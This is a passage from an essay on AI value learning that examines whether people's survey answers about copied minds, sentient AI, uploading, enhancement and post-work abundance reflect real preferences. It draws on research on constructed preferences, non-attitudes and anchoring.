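The economist Charles Plott proposed a rival theory in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. As Sugden (2024) describes it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences, but biases obscure them when a task is unfamiliar. With enough incentive and experience, people make considered choices that reflect those underlying preferences. If Plott is right, a short question about copies measures existing preferences poorly, and practice would improve the measurement.

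Experiments give Plott some support. According to Slovic, economists eventually made preference reversals disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the overall evidence mixed but list several experiments in which choices moved closer to standards of rationality with experience. One of these is a 2001 study by Sugden and two colleagues. Sugden himself cites it among the tests that went against Plott, because violations of the standard theory often persisted after repeated, paid practice. Both descriptions can be true, since choices may improve without becoming fully consistent.

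Even complete success in the laboratory would not show that people had a consistent preference to begin with, because a market that fines people for contradicting themselves gives them a reason to become consistent either way. Practice also needs a task that people can repeat. A shopper who buys the wrong coffee on Monday can buy a different one on Tuesday, but if a society legalises mass copying and regrets it, it cannot simply take back the resulting population of copies. Plott's theory therefore offers little help with a first answer about an unprecedented future, even if it is correct.

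The psychologist Daniel Kahneman rejected Plott's hypothesis because it treats rational behaviour as needing no explanation and uses psychology only to explain errors. In emails that Sugden reproduces, he defended the more modest idea that people's choices depend on context, but that people also prefer to answer in some contexts, such as when they are calm or have had time to think. His evidence was informal. He had asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing the one they had, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. Those asked about the lost ticket first often said no, then switched to yes when asked about the cash. Those asked about the cash first said yes to both. He inferred that people regard their answer about the cash as closer to what they really want.

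But he also found a problem where this didn't work. People had answered a public health question one way when it was described in lives saved and another way when it was described in lives lost. When he showed them the conflict, they were dumbfounded, and neither answer felt more like their own. "There are some choice problems for which the true self has no answer", he wrote. Sugden doubts that people have a true self to consult.

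A questioner could try Kahneman's test on copied minds by asking the same question twice, describing the copies once as parts of oneself and once as offspring, and then asking which answer the respondent stands by. Some people would have a firm view. Others would be dumbfounded, and it would be a mistake for a value learner to choose an answer for them and call it their preference. However, the test takes at least three questions, so Armstrong's one-step rule excludes it.

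### Choosing a life that nobody has lived

Philosophers have studied the same problem in decisions that change the person making them. On the usual account of rational choice, people estimate how good each outcome would be for them and how likely it is. L. A. Paul argues that people cannot make the first estimate for a transformative experience, at least not by imagining the outcome. Such an experience teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise and changes what they care about. Her best-known examples are having a first child and becoming a vampire. Friends who have become vampires may all say they love it, but becoming vampires changed their tastes. Paul suggests that people can still rationally choose such an experience to find out what the new life is like, or refuse it because they would rather not find out.

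Waking up as one of a thousand copies would surely qualify. But her argument is about lacking an experience, and in the case of copying, people also lack the concept. The sample question is also about what to permit. Citizens vote on laws about childbirth, combat and solitary confinement, mostly without having experienced these things, and few people think they should abstain.

One reply to Paul is that general values can guide a choice even when people can't imagine the outcome. Someone can refuse to be buried alive without knowing what it is like. Another is that people can rely on testimony from those who have already made the change, as prospective parents do. Testimony is less useful for copying, because no one has been copied yet, and the first people to describe it would be volunteers and their copies, who would owe their existence to the decision.

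Richard Pettigrew has a more systematic answer. He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like a group making a joint decision. If uᵢ(o) is how good outcome o is by the lights of self i, and αᵢ is the weight that self receives, the person chooses the outcome with the highest

V(o) = Σ αᵢ uᵢ(o)

where the weights add up to one. How to set the weights is a hard question even for an ordinary life. With copies there is an earlier difficulty. Suppose that today's self scores copying at −1 and every copy, once it exists, scores it at +1. If the copies together make up one future self and the weights are equal, the total is 0. If each copy is a separate self, the total is 999/1,001, or almost 1. Respondents disagree about exactly this count, so the formula cannot settle their dispute.

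### Whether outlandish cases are worth asking about

Kathleen Wilkes objected to thought experiments about personal identity because they leave out background conditions. If people divided like amoebae, for example, we would need to know how often it happened, whether they could prevent it, and what became of marriage, debts and promises. Without these details, readers will fill the gaps from the ordinary world, where institutions exist in their present form partly because people do not divide. The copies question leaves out just as much, including who pays for the hardware and whether a copy can leave, so respondents have to make their own assumptions.

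Adding detail would answer part of her objection, but it would require the lengthy description that Armstrong wants to avoid. It would not answer Jonathan Dancy's objection, which is that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another, depending on what else is present. An adult's free choice is normally a reason to permit what they chose. It may be a weaker reason, or none, when the choice creates a thousand other people who will live with the consequences and were never asked. If Dancy is right, a value learner cannot extend a verdict about one copy in a laboratory to a labour market full of copies, however carefully the respondent considered the laboratory case.

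Jakob Elster has pointed out that two complaints about strange cases often get mixed up. One is that moral principles are meant for this world and need not apply to any other. The other is that people judge such cases badly. A value learner can set the first complaint aside, since it asks about copies of people because someone may make them. If a company began making copies, legislators would have to decide what to do about it, even if philosophers can ignore people who divide like amoebae.

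The remaining complaint is about bad judgement, for which Edouard Machery has given a psychological explanation. People apply everyday concepts quickly by relying on features that normally go together, much like Armstrong's webs of connotations. Philosophical cases often separate those features, so the cues that make people reliable in daily life mislead them. Machery concludes that philosophers should suspend judgement about such cases.

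This may be too strict for someone trying to learn what people value, because experimenters also separate features to find out which one matters. A questioner could separate body and memory gradually. People already have opinions about a relative who has lost her memory to dementia and about a patient with a transplanted heart. The questioner could then ask about a patient whose memories doctors restore from a recording, and only later about a recording that runs in two places at once. Each step is smaller than going straight to the thousand copies. But a series of small steps can also lead people to a conclusion they would have rejected at the start, and a different series might have led the same people to a different conclusion.

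### When there may be no answer yet

The worries so far are compatible with a respondent having a true preference that is hard to elicit, but a more radical possibility is that no such preference exists. *Implications of evaluative indeterminacy and 'ontological crises' for AI alignment*, a rough project proposal, describes a view in the tradition of Wittgenstein and Quine on which people cannot make meaningful judgements about situations that are too unfamiliar. Derek Parfit tried to rebut this view in *Reasons and Persons* before presenting his own science-fiction cases about personal identity. He replied that such cases provoke strong beliefs in most of us, and that because these beliefs are about ourselves, we can learn from them what we take ourselves to be. Parfit is right that the reactions reveal something, but it may only be an unnoticed choice of concept, as with the two instant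 answers about copies.

The proposal also gives a more moderate version, in which judgements about unfamiliar cases are underdetermined. There may be standards for making these judgements properly, such as being consistent and knowing the relevant facts, but the result could still depend on where a person started or on details the standards leave open. For example, two groups might learn the same facts about copying and reason equally well, but one first hears about copies through a story about twins and the other through a comparison with backup files. They might end up with different concepts of a person, neither of them mistaken. Longer reflection would then give each group an answer, but it would be wrong to say that either group had discovered what it wanted all along.

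A good objection to the claim that people cannot want what they have no concept of is that they can intend their words to refer to whatever the truth turns out to be. A medieval merchant who wanted gold and not an imitation wanted a particular metal, although nobody could say what made it that metal until chemists learned about elements. Someone who cares about conscious beings may likewise care about whichever systems really are conscious, even if they can't yet identify them. This works for gold because there was a fact about what gold is, which chemists could discover. It may work for consciousness, if there is a fact about which systems have experiences. It looks much less promising for the number of persons among a thousand copies, because we might know every physical and mental fact and still have to decide how to count them.

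Philosophers of vagueness would say that a person definitely wants something in such cases if they would want it on every acceptable way of making the vague term precise. If what they want depends on how the term is made precise, their preference is so far indeterminate. For example, anyone who cares about suffering can object to the original tormenting a copy for fun without first choosing a theory of identity, because a conscious being suffers without having agreed to it whether the copy is a part of the original, a kind of child or a stranger. But most people today probably have no determinate view on whether the original may delete a copy that has run for a year, since this discards a duplicate on one reading and kills someone on another.

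General values such as avoiding suffering and keeping choices open therefore apply to a wider range of futures than specific ones do, as the reply to Paul supposed. But general values can also split into parts that conflict. *Implications of evaluative indeterminacy and ‘ontological crises’ for AI alignment* gives pleasure and desire satisfaction as an example. People who care about welfare rarely have to choose between these today, because getting what you want and feeling good mostly coincide. They would have to choose if someone edited a copy to feel blissful while failing at everything it tried to do. Suffering is a more stable concept, but a copy can suffer only if it is conscious, and a future science of the mind might replace the everyday notion of consciousness with several others.

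Keeping choices open is a reason to wait before anyone makes copies in bulk, but it is a less clear guide once a copy is running. Deleting the copy may be killing, so going back to a world without copies is already a contested option. Pausing the copy preserves more options for everybody else than for the copy.

### What a questioner can ask now

Gregory and colleagues compare the designer of a survey about unpriced goods to an architect who builds a defensible expression of value, rather than an archaeologist who uncovers one. They recommend finding out which aspects of a good matter to people and then asking about those, because people asked for one overall verdict on something complicated tend to consider only a few of its aspects. On this approach, the copies question should be split into narrower ones. A person today can say whether an owner may hurt a copy if it is conscious, whether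 a copy that objects to its work should be able to refuse, and whether deleting a copy is worse than pausing it. They can also say who they would trust to decide the rest, and whether they would want more time before their own answer counted.

Respondents cannot say how many people there would be, or how much one copy's interests should count relative to one human's. They also cannot reliably predict how being a copy would feel. They are least able to give an overall verdict, because it depends on all of these. They will still give one if a questioner insists, for the reasons Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave in 1980.

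Breaking up the question creates another problem, because the architect picks the parts and nobody has a full list of the parts that matter in a society of copies. Slovic reports that the philosopher Douglas MacLean had a similar worry about doctors. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the treatments, the doctor helps shape those preferences, and has to do so knowingly and without dominating the patient. MacLean had no simple rule for this but thought it would take a longer and more interactive conversation than usual. Fischhoff reached a compatible conclusion about surveys. The EPA's *Eliciting Environmental Values A Constructivist Approach*, which summarizes a project he began in 1995, includes among its aims a method for situations where people cannot be expected to give meaningful answers within a survey interview.

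A value learner also needs a way to represent missing answers rather than treating them as neutral, as Armstrong's toy model did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to representations that do not require complete preferences, such as a range of values instead of a single number. If a respondent's partial answers put a future of copied minds anywhere between −0.6 and 0.9, and a familiar future at 0.5, the system should record that the respondent does not currently rank either above the other. Using the midpoint, 0.15, would rank the familiar future higher, a comparison the respondent never made.

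## Surveys about digital minds, enhanced humans and abundance

Researchers have asked thousands of people, most of them American, short questions about digital minds, uploading and human enhancement. The answers show how the public would probably react if someone proposed one of these things now, which matters to legislators and companies. It is harder to tell what respondents had in mind, or whether they would give the same answers if they understood the proposal better.

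### Majorities for and against a ban

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, ran its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of Americans in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*). *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples from the November and December 2024 wave. Ipsos and other panels recruited 1,099 adults to match the census, and another 1,510 came from Prolific, an online platform that academics often use. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 66% in the Ipsos sample and 57% in the Prolific sample.

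Those percentages exclude everyone who chose "No opinion". Other questions in the same wave suggest how uncertain respondents were. Asked whether sentient robots or AIs are possible, 35% of the Ipsos sample said yes, 25% said no and 40% were not sure. Asked whether any exist already, 17% said yes and 38% were not sure. People can consistently oppose building something that may be impossible, but a value learner that recorded only the 66% would not capture how many respondents doubted that a ban would apply to anything.

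Fewer Prolific users were unsure (34% and 25% on the same two questions), and more of them had had a conversation with a robot or AI (64%, against 29% of the Ipsos sample). They were also more educated, more liberal and less religious, so familiarity with AI may not be why fewer were unsure. The differences that Pauketat and her colleagues examined, including exposure to AI, accounted for less than 8% of the gap between the samples in caution about sentient AI.

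*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) gives the exact statement as "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." The questionnaire used "robots/AIs" for anything intelligent that humans build, including robots, problem-solving software and virtual copies of human brains. Someone who pictures a warehouse robot that has started to feel pain will probably react differently from someone who pictures a copy of their late father. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), moral concern for the well-being of AI was higher than predicted in 2021 and had risen significantly by 2023, but this rise doesn't show which kind of AI people had in mind.

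The institute asked about the ban twice in 2023, with different questions around it. In the main survey, which emphasised moral issues, 62% agreed. The Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety* reports that 69% agreed in a supplement that emphasised risk and safety and began around the time the main survey ended. Each survey had a margin of error of about three points, so chance alone would rarely produce a seven-point gap. The two surveys had different respondents, but the surrounding questions are the most likely explanation.

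Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, got a very different result from a similar question. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Only 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, while 41% of the public and 66% of the researchers disagreed.

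Part of the difference from AIMS comes from how the surveys count people who took neither side. In this survey, they were the remaining 28% of the public. If we leave them out, as AIMS leaves out people with no opinion, support rises to 43%. That is still 14 points below the 57% AIMS found in the same year on Prolific, which Dreksler and her colleagues also used to recruit their public sample. The wording may explain this gap. AIMS defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, "such as happiness and suffering", while the other survey's definition of subjective experience began with having a single point of view on the world and mentioned pleasure and pain only as examples. Respondents may see more reason to prevent machines that suffer than machines that have a point of view.

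The same 825 people were more supportive of a ban when it was up to companies. 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 31% disagreed. People can consistently think that something is wrong and that the government should not forbid it. Still, a survey designer could find the public either for or against conscious machines, depending on whether the question was about companies or the government.

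### What people assume about a conscious machine

Dreksler and her colleagues asked for forecasts in two ways. Some respondents gave a probability for each of several years, and the public's median probability that a machine with subjective experience would exist by 2100 was 60%. Others gave a year for each of several probabilities, and the public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075. These answers are inconsistent. On a separate question, the public's median probability that such a machine would never exist was 25%, which is also hard to reconcile with a 90% chance by 2075. The researchers point out that people who had to name a year could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts earlier. The two methods agreed fairly well about when the chance would reach 50%, so people may have had a rough sense of "around the middle of the century" and improvised their other answers.

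The survey found the most agreement on safeguards, with 85% of the public thinking that AI developers should start putting them in place now to prevent potential risks and harms. But the statement didn't specify who might be harmed. Someone who worries that conscious machines will attack people and someone who worries that people will torture conscious machines could both agree with it, though they would want different safeguards. Dreksler and her colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which concern was behind the support. Fear for humans probably explains a large part of it, since 59% of the public also thought that machines with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without.

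Most of the public also thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, but there was no listed ability for which a majority of the researchers thought this. The public seems to have assumed that because a good human therapist has feelings, an AI therapist would need them too. People who reason this way will attribute consciousness to any program that does a human job well, and overlook it in a system that suffers but has no job they recognise.

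Respondents then considered an AI system they were confident had subjective experience. They tended to agree that it should have respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give pets. Large majorities thought it should be accountable for its actions and behave honestly and fairly. They were least willing to give it autonomy, access to energy and updates, or civil and political rights such as citizenship or a vote.

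This is a strange combination. People look after pets without holding them morally responsible, and they hold companies responsible without worrying about the companies' happiness. The answers make more sense if respondents judged each item by the nearest familiar case, and the questionnaire had already suggested pets as one. The answers about voting are particularly hard to use because people can give the same answer for different reasons. One person may refuse a digital mind the vote because it is a machine, and another because its owner could quickly create a million voters. A legal limit on copying would remove only the second objection.

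Dreksler and her colleagues warn that most people have thought little about the subject, so their answers may be unstable, and that a definition stressing pleasure and pain may make people more sceptical that AI could have subjective experience. The order of the questions also matters. Everyone first said which mental capacities consciousness, sentience and agency require, and then predicted when AI would have them. They read the full definition only after that, and then answered four blocks of questions in random order. Randomising the blocks spreads their influence on one another across the sample but doesn't remove it from any individual's answers. The public took a median of 18 minutes to complete the survey. Under Armstrong's one-step rule, almost everything after the opening question would count as contaminated.

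### Uploading, with help from television

Uploading means transferring a human mind to a computer, usually by scanning the brain. The 2023 AIMS supplement asked 1,099 American adults about it in two ways. One item was a bare statement of support for people using future technology to upload their minds. The other first gave the arguments that uploaded people might use fewer resources, live longer without disease and become more intelligent, but might no longer be truly human and might neglect the real world. Pauketat and colleagues report general opposition to uploading.

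Adding the arguments made the question fairer, but both versions are worded as if people would be uploading "their minds", and neither raises the possibility that the person dies and a computer runs a very good imitation. A respondent who has never thought of this will weigh longer life against loss of humanity and may consider the question settled.

In 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found that familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval of mind uploading, while people who cared more about moral purity or were more easily disgusted tended to condemn it. People who were anxious about death and people who condemned suicide were also more accepting, according to *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024). In 2021, Laakasuo's group linked approval to Machiavellianism, a personality trait involving a manipulative attitude to other people. Both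 samples were better educated than the general population, and both studies dealt with uploading that destroys the brain.

These correlations suggest that people respond to uploading as if it were something else, although we can't tell from them what any one person was thinking. Some seem to see it as an escape from death, and others as a violation of the body. Science fiction fans have at least seen the idea play out in stories, although those stories were written to entertain. In the AIMS supplement, people who identified as science fiction fans were also more supportive of protecting sentient AIs.

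Thornton and her colleagues tried to give people a more vivid picture. Between February 2023 and February 2024, 128 people recruited through Prolific visited a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters, using clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. In *Upload*, Nathan dies after a car accident and lives on as an avatar in a luxurious virtual resort. In *Soma*, Simon has his brain scanned after a car crash and wakes nearly ninety years later, after a disaster has left almost nothing of humanity except brain scans. The average visit lasted 71 minutes.

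At the end, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying, and many were unsure. In a 2020 online study of 82 people, just over a quarter had said they would, and almost twice as many had said they wouldn't. Thornton reads the difference as growing acceptance, but the clips or differences between the two small groups could equally explain it. The study can't show which explanation is right because nobody answered the same questions without seeing the clips.

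When asked about identity, most people wanted to survive as the original, though 28% would also accept surviving as a copy. Most worried that they would not truly be themselves. Three of the questions and their answer options came from a scene in the video game *Soma*, so participants had to describe their future existence in phrases scripted for its character Simon. Only a minority called it a direct continuation of their previous self, as Simon does. The most common choice was to call it a new chapter.

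Thornton concludes that participants were closest to a theory called branching identity, on which the original and the copy are equally you at the moment of copying. But people who believed this would have little reason to care whether they survived as the original, and most of these participants did care. It is more likely that they had no theory of identity and liked the phrase "a new chapter" because people already use it for divorce, emigration and retirement, all of which leave one person with one past. A value learner that took the phrase literally would conclude that most people expect to survive uploading, when many of them feared they wouldn't.

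Participants also finished the sentence "If I was an upload, I would feel...". One wrote "Incomplete, I would not feel like myself", and another was curious about "a brand (brave) new world". These are honest first reactions to two pieces of fiction. When participants ranked the attractions of uploading, being there for loved ones after death came first by a wide margin. Their greatest worry was mental abuse or torture, followed by the loss of life's meaning. Because they needed no theory of identity to care about their families or fear torture, an answer such as "don't let anyone torture uploads" is safer to act on than the finding that 38% said yes.

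### The same enhancement, for a patient or a superhuman

Surveys about enhancement usually describe a particular device, and people's answers depend on which device it is. In 2005 Arras and Cerqui asked more than 2,000 visitors to a robotics exhibition about having a mobile phone implanted in their brain, and most reacted badly. Mobile phones then made calls and sent text messages, so the question was about implanting an annoying device. We can learn very little from the answers about how people would view a future in which some people think a thousand times faster than others.

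In 2016 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked a representative sample of Americans about a more ambitious implant, a brain chip that would help healthy people concentrate and process information. Thornton and colleagues report that about two-thirds were worried about such chips and would not want one. In the accompanying focus groups, participants were particularly wary of turning healthy people into "superhumans". A 2022 study by Sattler and Pietralla likewise found more acceptance of technology that restores normal function than of technology that goes beyond it.

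Support for gene editing depends heavily on its purpose. When Pew asked Americans in 2018 about changing a baby's genes, about seven in ten thought it appropriate if the aim was to treat a serious disease that the baby would otherwise be born with. Only about one in five thought so if the aim was to make the baby more intelligent. Both procedures alter an embryo's DNA, so opinion about gene editing itself can't explain the difference. People approve of medicine and recognise the first case as medicine. In 2021 Pew asked about the widespread use of gene editing to reduce a baby's risk of serious disease, and about four in ten were not sure whether it would be good or bad for society.

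Many people probably do value the distinction between treatment and enhancement, and it helps that they can explain it. But the distinction depends on a stable idea of what is normal, which widespread enhancement would change. If most children could remember everything they read, parents of a child who couldn't might see a gene edit for memory as treatment rather than enhancement. Respondents in 2018 didn't have to say whether they meant normal by current or future standards, so a learner that had recorded "treatment yes, enhancement no" would have to work out which they meant.

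The 2023 AIMS supplement also asked people to agree or disagree with "a global ban on the development of AI-enhanced humans", and support was strong. The questionnaire defined robots, sentience and large language models, but not "AI-enhanced humans". The phrase could cover a deaf woman with an AI-assisted hearing implant or a person whose mental abilities far exceed those of ordinary adults. Presumably few people wanted to ban the hearing implant. Support for a ban also doesn't show how people think enhanced humans should be treated if they exist anyway, which is the subject of the third sample question.

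### A life with nothing missing

An economy that needs no human labour could in principle give people whatever experiences they liked. Robert Nozick's well-known thought experiment tests whether that would be enough. He imagined an experience machine that could make someone floating in a tank believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. When researchers describe the machine and ask people whether they would plug in for life, most refuse. Philosophers have often taken this as evidence that people want contact with reality and not just pleasant experiences.

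In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the starting point by asking students to imagine learning that they had lived their whole lives so far in such a machine, and could now stay connected or return to reality. They split roughly evenly when he told them nothing about their real life, and also when he told them they were really a rich artist living in Monaco. When he told them they were really in a high-security prison, the great majority preferred to stay in the machine.

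If people cared most about contact with reality, more of them would probably have left. De Brigard attributed much of the usual refusal to enter the machine to status quo bias, the same bias that Armstrong accepts in his default penalty. I am not sure how much of it is mere bias, since returning to reality also means leaving family and friends, and people who love their children may not want to leave them even after learning that they are simulated. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later found that people were more willing to take a pill that gives pleasant experiences than to enter the machine. Part of the objection therefore seems to be to the tank and the wires, which a future of abundance might not involve.

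Thornton's participants faced a milder version of the problem when they chose between living forever and a fixed period of extra life of a length they could choose. The extension was more popular, with 41%. More than a third preferred immortality, and roughly a quarter wanted neither, including one who explained, "There is a charm in becoming compost." Several people who rejected immortality expected to be bored or lonely, and one compared it to serving a life sentence. They were imagining their present life continued for thousands of years, with the same capacity for boredom and no way to end it. Some of those who wanted immortality did so only on the condition that they could end their life if they wished. The two groups may differ more in whether they assumed they would be able to die than in what they consider a good life.

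Writers who describe ideal societies face a similar problem. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. A reader who dislikes such a description may be rejecting the society or only the short description of it. Likewise, a question about whether everyone should receive the same income once nobody needs to work specifies a rule about money but leaves respondents to imagine how people spend their days. If they picture unemployment, with its isolation and loss of status, they will be judging a condition that exists because most other people have jobs.

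### From public reactions to lasting preferences

The surveys are still useful. A government planning to regulate conscious AI needs to know that its citizens are more cautious than AI researchers, and a company selling brain implants should know that customers will accept a treatment more readily than an enhancement. For these purposes it doesn't matter whether people have understood the technology, because they will vote and buy with whatever understanding they have. The effects of wording are also informative, because campaigners will choose their words as carefully as pollsters do.

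A value learner has to separate what people are reacting to from what they care about, and asking for reasons is one way to start. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short written answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion and others meant unpopular views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the answers, which averaged 40 words, as "top of mind" and probably shaped by what respondents had recently seen in the media. If people disagree this much about what truthfulness means in a product many of them have used, they are unlikely to agree more about what "sentience" or "copy" means. But even 40-word answers can show that two people who both ask for truthfulness want different things,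 which yes-or-no answers would have hidden.

Reasons help less when everyone lacks the same concept, and public opinion may also change once the technology exists. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025, asking them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The experts expected that by 2050 a substantial part of the public would believe in digital minds and society would be divided over the question. They also expected the public to greatly underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or flourish. Caviola and Saad caution that they probably recruited too many people who already thought the subject important. If the experts are right, a value learner that waited until 2050 to repeat the AIMS questions would get answers from people who had lived alongside digital minds for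 a decade and still misjudged what was at stake for those minds.

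## Experiments on quick answers about unfamiliar things

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. A yes to the thousand copies may be one, but the answer alone doesn't show whether it is. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to distinguish real preferences from improvised answers, such as asking again later, changing the wording, or asking about something that doesn't exist.

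### Asking the same people twice

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the American political scientist Philip Converse used interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several political issues, people's answers in one interview poorly predicted their answers in the next. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this as the landmark evidence that many respondents had no stable attitude to measure.

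On the question Converse emphasized most, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. This suggests that the low agreement came from guessing rather than from people changing their minds. People who are changing their minds should move further from their first answers as time passes, while guesses are equally likely to match after any interval.

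Suppose a fraction s of respondents hold a stable view and always report it, while the rest flip a fair coin between two options each time. Half of the coin-flippers will repeat themselves by luck, so the share who answer alike twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

If 60% answer alike, s is 20%. Three in five people repeated their answer, but only one in five had a view.

Real surveys break the assumptions behind this estimate. If a fifth of the people without a view remember their first answer and repeat it, agreement reaches 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 60% even when nobody has a view. If people without a view say yes 70% of the time because yes sounds friendlier, they match themselves 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and 60% agreement then implies that only about 5% of people have a view. Careless mistakes lower agreement instead. If people with a view misreport it one time in ten, they match themselves only 82% of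 the time, and 60% agreement implies that about 31% have a view. The formula also ignores people who sincerely changed their mind between the two interviews.

People's answers to hard choices are somewhat unstable even when every concept is familiar. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated six of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had one elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no elderly dependents. The study's 82 participants split 53% to 47%, and on average each person gave their own more common answer 86% of the time, compared with at least 99% on three easy pairs.

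The coin formula doesn't apply directly here, because this measure counts a person's most frequent answer. If someone flipped a coin 20 times, the more frequent side would come up about 59% of the time on average. If everyone were either perfectly steady or flipping coins, 86% would mean that roughly two-thirds were steady. Participants changed their answers more on pairs they found difficult, although they knew what a patient and a dependent were. People can therefore give unstable answers when they understand both options well but find it hard to choose between them.

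*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used a similar design with more than 400 people and checked whether the decision process behind each person's choices changed between sessions. A value learner should presumably follow the new answers of someone who has changed their mind, but someone who is wavering has no settled preference for it to follow.

### A law that did not exist and a technology few people knew

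In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed that the government should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act. There was no such act, yet about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, about a tenth or fewer gave one.

Nobody can have a considered view of an invented law, so asking about one removes the guesswork in the coin calculation. But the answers may not have been random. Someone who distrusts the government may want to repeal any act, and would probably say so again a month later. That preference is real, though it isn't about the Public Affairs Act itself. Similarly, a person might support a ban on sentient AI because they would ban almost anything new from a technology company.

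Carbon capture and storage, which collects carbon dioxide from sources such as power stations and buries it, is a better comparison for the futures at issue here. It is a real technology, and few people in the Netherlands knew much about it when Marjolein de Best-Waldhober, Dancker Daamen and André Faaij studied Dutch opinion for *Informed and uninformed public opinions on CO2 capture and storage technologies in the Netherlands* (2009). In one sample, given a conventional questionnaire, many people who knew little or nothing about the technology rated it anyway, and their ratings could change within minutes. Another sample first read and evaluated expert information about the consequences of several versions of the technology, and on the whole found those versions acceptable. The researchers concluded that the uninformed ratings poorly predicted what people would think once they knew more.

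Most of these respondents lacked facts that experts could supply, but no expert could provide an agreed way of counting copies. Whoever writes the briefing also decides which consequences people consider, so an informed opinion partly reflects the briefing.

### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed that people without a preference may still answer consistently. The repeated-question test assumes that they will contradict themselves. The researchers played an unpleasant high-pitched sound for 30 seconds to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked one group whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, and another whether they would do it for 50 cents. Both groups then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. They did this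 nine times, for real money, under rules that made naming their true price the best strategy.

The people who had first considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had first considered 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups still sensibly asked for more to hear longer sounds, and the averages across the experiment were 28, 49 and 66 cents for the three durations. The gap between the groups didn't shrink over the nine rounds, even as people kept hearing the sound.

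Participants might have taken the 50 cents as a hint that the sound was harmful. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues asked another 90 students to turn the first three digits of their social security number into a price, so that 678 became $6.78, and to consider listening for that amount. The sounds now lasted up to ten minutes. Students with below-median numbers asked for $3.55 on average and those with above-median numbers for $5.76, though neither group had any reason to think that their social security numbers were related to the sound.

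Competition didn't remove the effect of the starting price either. In a third experiment, students bid against one another in small groups to be paid for listening. Bids within a group moved closer together, but groups that had started from 10 cents stayed well below those that had started from a dollar. Winners in the 10-cent groups earned an average of 8 cents per sound, compared with 59 cents in the dollar groups.

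This result matters more for value learning than any of the others in this section. The participants knew the relevant facts and had just had the experience. Their answers were stable and varied sensibly with duration. An observer who saw only one group would have found an orderly set of preferences and had no reason to doubt that they existed before the experiment. The arbitrariness was visible only because the experimenters had given different people different starting numbers. Inconsistent answers are some evidence that a person had no settled preference, but consistent answers are much weaker evidence that they had one.

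Suppose a questioner asks some people whether ten copies of one person would be too many, asks others the same about ten thousand, and then asks everyone how many copies the law should allow. If people judge copies the way they judge sounds, the second group will name much larger numbers, and both groups will sensibly lower their limits if the copies can't support themselves. A value learner that talked to either group would infer a coherent policy, but the two policies might differ by a factor of a hundred.

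Keeping only the first answer, as Armstrong's one-step rule does, protects it from the influence of earlier questions but not from that of a number in the question itself. The first answer can also be the least informative. In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues gave 44 students three different sounds, each with its own hypothetical offer. On the first sound, 55% of those offered 10 cents and 73% of those offered 90 cents said they would listen again, a difference small enough to be chance. By the third sound, the figures were 41% and 82%. People had become more sensitive to the amount, but the first offer still influenced how much they wanted. When they named their own price for the third sound, those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who had started at 90 asked for 63, although by then both groups had considered the same three offers.

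The starting numbers didn't seem to change how people ranked the sound against other unpleasant experiences. In the experiment with social security numbers, students also ranked it against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that they had bought spoiled milk, and its place in the ranking didn't depend on their number. Nor did the first offer detectably change whether people preferred 30 seconds of the sound to 30 seconds with a finger in a tightened vise. The arbitrariness isn't limited to money, however. People who first compared a drink of vinegar and Gatorade with one minute of the sound were later willing to hear up to 82 seconds of it, on average, to avoid the drink. For those who first considered three minutes, the average limit was 162 seconds. The rate at which people trade one thing for another seems arbitrary, as in the earlier study of 34 causes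 of death, and Armstrong's weights are such rates.

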